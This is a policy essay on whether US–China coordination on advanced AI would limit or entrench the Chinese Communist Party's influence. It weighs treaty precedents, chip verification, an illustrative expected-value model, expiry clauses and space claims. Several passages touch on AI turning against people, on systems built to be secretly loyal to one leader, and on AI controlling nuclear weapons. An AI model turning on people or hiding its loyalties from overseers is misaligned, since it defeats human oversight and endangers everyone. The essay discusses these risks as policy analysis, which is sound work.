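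In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must therefore be ready to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. The first point is persuasive, but China can respond with pressure of its own, as it did in 2025 when it answered American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need. The two governments soon agreed a truce.

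The United States may also be able to slow down without a deal. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind but would be 13–14 months behind if they could not learn from American ones. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would wait longer for models to copy, so the gap might hardly change. Restricting American companies' computing would shrink the lead more but probably not eliminate it. This is a good argument for a delay of some months but a much weaker one for a ten-year halt, during which China could build its own chips and overtake the United States.

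The next chance for an agreement is the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December, which Trump says Xi will attend (AiF, *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026). The summit is unlikely to produce global rules, because the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. In July, American officials were already treating the summit mainly as a setting for another Trump–Xi meeting (Patrick, *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, 2026).

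The United States and China have perhaps a 5% chance of signing a verifiable limit on advanced AI before Trump's term ends in January 2029. A serious accident could raise that chance considerably. In the meantime, they could define what counts as an incident, test inspection methods at a few data centres and exchange counts of their largest computing sites. None of this would require either country to slow down, and they would have less left to work out if they later decided to.

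## Would coordination with China reduce its influence or secure it?

An agreement on advanced AI meant to limit the Chinese party-state's influence could end up guaranteeing it. China has no reason to sign an agreement that leaves it worse off, so any agreement it signs will probably give it some say over what happens next.

Something similar happened with nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises as nuclear powers only countries that had exploded a nuclear bomb before 1967. China qualifies because it tested one in October 1964, but India does not because its first test was in 1974. The treaty probably stopped many countries from getting the bomb, but it also gave a lasting legal status to the countries that had it by the cutoff date.

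### What China would want in return

Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the AI Futures Project's plan for delaying superintelligence until 2040 would give China access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up, and eventually a place near the frontier. Washington would find these concessions the hardest to accept. But if a deal preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment. Inspectors can't settle this disagreement, because it is about what each country gets, not whether either is cheating.

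Forethought suggests a deal that would keep the American lead. China might let the United States alone take AI through its fastest period of improvement if America credibly committed to share power and benefits afterwards and to respect Chinese sovereignty. China would give up its chance of winning the race, but would no longer have to fear that America would win and then remove the Communist Party from power. Even this deal would secure some Chinese influence, because the party would gain a promise of survival that it doesn't have now.

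Forethought thinks America should want such a deal too, because 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie. That is true for a government that mainly wants its people to be safe and rich. But a longtermist who thinks every extra galaxy adds the same amount of value would need another reason to want a deal, since the two options are worth the same on average.

### Fewer disasters

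Preventing an AI takeover is the most obvious reason to coordinate with China. Rodriguez and Cox report that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn against people under current conditions. He estimates that the chance of total catastrophe would be about 15% if governments followed his plan.

Many people think the risk of catastrophe is much lower, but a deal doesn't have to reduce it by much to be worthwhile. An American lead might reduce the expected share of the future under lasting Communist Party rule by a little over one percentage point, and the chance of Chinese domination by perhaps three points. A deal would outweigh both benefits if it cut the risk of catastrophe by five points more than a lead did. Supporters of a lead can reply that America could use its extra time to make AI safer, though it would have to choose to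 do so.

Some cooperation on safety requires no bargain over power. Rendall and colleagues note that during the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which are locks that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It could similarly give China methods for preventing misalignment. But better methods would also remove an obstacle to lock-in, which requires AI that reliably obeys the party. Sharing them still seems worthwhile, because a misaligned Chinese superintelligence would endanger everyone.

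A deal should also make war less likely, because verified restraint would remove the motive Katzke and Futerman see for attacking a rival's superintelligence project. The danger would return if the deal collapsed, because both countries would by then have many more chips to race with. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo proposes that the countries would then destroy all the computing capacity they had built since signing.

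The plan would put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, so that each side could easily destroy the other's. Friedman objects that this could encourage both governments to strike first in a crisis, since whoever waited might lose everything. The deal might therefore reduce the risk of war while it lasted but increase that risk when it began to fail.

### Time to think

Coordination could also give people time to discuss what they want from the future before anyone settles the matter by force. MacAskill (2026), in *Idea*, proposes that governments agree in advance on a threshold for the start of very rapid AI progress, with an expert panel to confirm when AI has crossed it. The United States would then pause its most advanced AI development for a month and call an international convention. By then, AI should be able to help the delegates think.

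A month is very short for this. The Americans who wrote their constitution in 1787 took almost four months to design a government for about four million people. The AI Futures Project's plan would allow roughly a decade. Because of censorship, a longer debate in China might produce few new ideas about who should hold power, but debate elsewhere could still improve the part of the future that the Communist Party doesn't control.

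### Limits on both governments

An agreement could restrain an American president as well as the Chinese Communist Party. As Kokotajlo points out, a president can't use nuclear weapons to take over the United States, but superintelligence would be extremely useful in a domestic power struggle.

His plan would require companies to publish records of how they train their models. Anyone could then see what goals a company was giving its AI, which would make it much harder to build a system that was secretly loyal to one person. This would help America more than China, where an AI's loyalty to the party doesn't have to be secret.

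A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that American companies would stay independent. The commenter argued that if the government took superintelligence seriously enough to make a deal with China, it would probably take over the companies too. The president might then control all of America's most advanced AI. To prevent this, Congress would need to divide control of AI before the president negotiated a deal.

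### Freezing China's share

The AI Futures Project expects its plan to produce such fast economic growth that governments agree to limit it to one doubling a year. If every economy grew at the same rate, China would keep its present share of world output, about 17%. After a peaceful American lead of a year or two, China's share might be only 5–10%.

A slowdown could also raise China's share of influence, even if the United States gave it no algorithms, because a long industrial expansion suits China better than a sudden burst of software progress. A ten-year delay would give China time to build chip factories and robots.

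The best reply is that a freeze could limit China's influence as well as protect it, because governments would not have to divide everything by present strength. China owns only about 5–8% of the world's AI computing power, and an agreement that fixed its share at that level would hold it below what it could probably build by 2040. Beijing would be unlikely to accept this without getting something else in return.

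A related complaint is that a common limit on AI would slow the democracies more than China, because America is ahead and would reach the limit first, and that China could use the delay to catch up. Forethought replies that leaders in both countries have reasons to dislike very rapid change, since an economy that doubled every six months could threaten whoever was in power. Kokotajlo, who expects an American slowdown to slow China too, now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

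### Protecting the party from pressure

Kokotajlo compares the cooperation he wants with the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. The two governments distrusted each other, and Soviet spies were stealing atomic secrets, but their staffs talked constantly and planned the war together. The alliance also harmed people under Soviet control. At Yalta in February 1945, Roosevelt and Churchill accepted Stalin's promise of free elections in Poland, and communists then ruled the country until 1989. But the Soviet army already occupied Poland, so refusing to deal with Stalin might not have helped the Poles.

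In 1975 the Soviet Union, the United States and 33 other countries signed the Helsinki Final Act, which accepted Europe's existing borders and committed governments to respect human rights. Many Western critics thought it abandoned Eastern Europe to Moscow. But activists in Moscow and Prague used the human rights promise to expose abuses, and Western diplomats raised their cases at later review meetings. Recognising the borders did not save communist rule, though historians disagree about how much this pressure weakened it.

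The party might be harder to weaken in this way, because AI could help it find and stop such activists before they organised. A deal could also protect the party directly. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander describes a handover around 2040, after which thoroughly tested AI systems would control nuclear weapons and refuse to launch them for anyone attempting a coup. Human governments would still make ordinary policy. If governments also had these systems guard existing constitutions, the systems would protect American elections, but they would also protect the party from its own army and perhaps from its citizens. An agreement should therefore let AI guard borders and weapons, but not let it keep particular rulers in power.

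Friedman criticises the plan for addressing concentrated power mainly at the global frontier, when AI could also strengthen the party's control inside China. This criticism is fair, but it is a weaker argument against coordination in general, because the party can already buy facial recognition and train censored chatbots, and would keep doing so without a deal.

### Cheating and capture

The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could locate about 98.5% of the world's existing AI chips. *Introducing Plan A* assumes that a cheating government hides the other 1.5% and uses them to train the most dangerous AI it can. The project calculates that the hidden chips would take more than ten years to produce a decisive strategic advantage. An honest government would therefore be fairly safe at first but would face a growing risk if the deal lasted for decades.

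China might find it easier to hide a project than America would, because Chinese journalists can't investigate the military and whistleblowers have little protection. The plan would address this by finishing most of the work on alignment within a decade or two. Past arms agreements suggest that no one can count on a deal lasting much longer than that. The United States left the nuclear deal with Iran after about two years, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026.

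A longer halt would need an authority to run it, and somebody could take control of that authority. Scher and colleagues would put an Executive Council in charge of their proposed ban on superintelligence, with the United States and China as its only initial members. They want few members so the council can change the rules quickly. But membership would give Beijing a leading role in deciding what AI research every other country may do, possibly for decades.

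Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because without an agreement they expect a private company to build superintelligence, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. They would protect people from the new authority by giving it narrow powers, requiring transparency and having several countries share control. This is a good answer if superintelligence is close, but it is less convincing if the halt lasts for 40 years and the two governments come to like running it.

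A LessWrong discussion, *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, raises a similar worry about the AI Futures Project's plan. The critic argues that agreements are supposed to narrow what the parties can bargain over, while this one would leave too much to whoever had the most power. A defender of the plan accepts that the two governments could later replace a good agreement with a more authoritarian one, but says the same is true of every other plan. That is only partly right, because other plans would not first create a worldwide system for tracking chips, which would be very useful to a government that wanted to control AI for its own benefit.

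### An illustrative comparison

A calculation with invented numbers shows how these arguments fit together. Suppose a future led by Western democracies is worth 1, a catastrophe 0, and a future led by China *c*. If *c* is 0.5, a Chinese-led future is half as good as a Western-led one.

Seeking a lead gives a 20% chance of catastrophe, a 10% chance of a Chinese-led future and a 70% chance of a Western-led one. Its expected value is 0.7 + 0.1*c*.

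Coordination gives a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 90% chance of a shared future in which China has a 30% share. The shared future is worth 1 − 0.3(1 − *c*), so the expected value of coordination is 0.63 + 0.27*c*. The two options are about equal when *c* is 0.41, and coordination is better when *c* is higher.

Changing one assumption at a time can move that threshold a long way:

| Change to the starting numbers | Value of coordination | When coordination is better |
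|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 + 0.27*c* | *c* above 0.41 |
| Coordination cuts the risk of catastrophe only to 15% | 0.595 + 0.255*c* | *c* above 0.68 |
| China's share is 20% | 0.72 + 0.18*c* | Whenever *c* is at least 0 |
| Moral trade recovers half the value lost in China's share | 0.765 + 0.135*c* | Whenever *c* is at least 0 |
| Half of deals collapse into a worse race | 0.565 + 0.26*c* | *c* above 0.84 |

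Moral trade makes a large difference because it reduces how much everyone else loses from China's share. If it recovered slightly more than a quarter of the lost value, coordination would be the better option even if *c* were 0. But if China used its share to make threats, and this increased the loss by half, *c* would have to be above 0.67 for coordination to be the better option.

In the last row, China catches up before the deal fails, so the race that follows has a 25% chance of catastrophe, 25% of Chinese leadership and 50% of Western leadership. Friedman reports that the AI Futures Project puts the chance of its agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%. If a collapse only restored the original race, the threshold would stay at 0.41. This is a good argument for Kokotajlo's rule about destroying new data centres, although that rule has its own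 risks.

The calculation also assumes that Western-led futures stay democratic. Suppose instead that a quarter of the Western-led future is likely to fall under a dictator no better than the party. If that risk is the same with or without a deal, the threshold falls to 0.34. If coordination halves the risk by spreading power more widely, coordination is better even when *c* is 0.

Estimating *c* is very hard. Suppose again that a decent future is worth 1 and the best possible one 1,000. If a Western-led future has a 2% chance of being the best one and a Chinese-led future has a 1% chance, *c* is about 0.52. If the chances are 1% and zero, *c* is about 0.09. The chances differ by one percentage point in both cases, but coordination is the better choice only in the first. Negotiators can do little about *c*, but they can influence how much a deal reduces risk, how large a share China gets and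 what happens if the deal fails.

### Expiry dates and reviews

Negotiators could make an agreement less likely to entrench anyone by giving it an end date. Forethought recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse after a set period, for example 20 years, unless governments renew them. If AI greatly sped up the pace of change, they could instead lapse after a certain amount of computation. Thomas Jefferson made a similar proposal to James Madison, arguing that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living.

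Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global communications satellite network, is an encouraging example. It began under interim agreements in 1964. Negotiations on permanent terms started in 1969, and those terms took effect in 1973. Forethought thinks that starting with temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join a project dominated by the United States, which had more than half the votes under the interim terms but less than half under the permanent ones.

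Countries can later remove an agreement's expiry date. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally had a 25-year term, but its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. An end date could also be dangerous if it let both countries resume a race on a known day. Scher and colleagues would keep their proposed halt until researchers had a record of solving alignment problems over several years and experts agreed that the methods worked. It would make sense for limits on dangerous AI to last until it was safe to lift them, while council seats, votes and shares of resources expired on a fixed date.

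A promise to review an agreement is weaker than an expiry date. After ten years, the UN Charter required the General Assembly to consider holding a conference on revising the Charter. In 1955 the Assembly agreed in principle to hold one, but it never has. Any permanent member of the Security Council can block an amendment, so the countries that won the Second World War still have their vetoes. China's seat kept its veto when it passed from one government to another in 1971. A review clause would work better if a country's special powers ended unless the review renewed them.

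Friedman prefers to start with limited inspections, concessions that either side can reverse, and a notice period before a country can leave the agreement. The order of the concessions would matter because America could stop selling chips to China if the agreement failed, but couldn't take back an algorithm that Chinese engineers had learned.

### Bans on irreversible steps

An agreement could also forbid both governments from taking steps their successors couldn't undo. They could promise not to build AI that enforces a constitution forever, not to give one leader permanent control of the army's AI, and not to make officials' loyalty irreversible. Because the same rules would apply in Washington, Beijing would find it harder to dismiss them as an attack on the party.

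A Chinese promise about domestic politics would be hard to enforce. In the 1984 Joint Declaration, China promised Britain that Hong Kong would keep its way of life for 50 years after the 1997 handover. In 2017 the Chinese foreign ministry said the declaration no longer had any practical significance, and in 2020 Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong. Inspectors would also struggle to tell whether a police robot was following ordinary orders or guarding the party's rule permanently.

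### Delayed claims on space

Rules about space should be easier to enforce because other countries can see large launches. Forethought suggests a law or treaty could forbid travel beyond the solar system without international agreement, except for scientific missions. Limits on claims within the solar system could take effect once the space economy reached 1% of Earth's. Governments might accept such rules more easily now, while most of them think large-scale settlement is far away.

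The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 is a useful precedent. Seven countries had claimed parts of the continent, and some of the claims overlapped. Under the treaty, existing claims were left as they were, new ones were banned, and nothing a country did while the treaty was in force could strengthen its case. The treaty has held for more than 60 years, though no country has had much to gain from breaking it. Countries would have far more to gain from breaking a similar agreement on space.

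Delaying any division of space would probably reduce China's share if governments eventually divided it by population, since China's population is shrinking. Delay would also give the Chinese Communist Party more time to change or lose power before any permanent division. China's government might still agree to wait, because the United States has better rockets for now and could otherwise claim the best places first.
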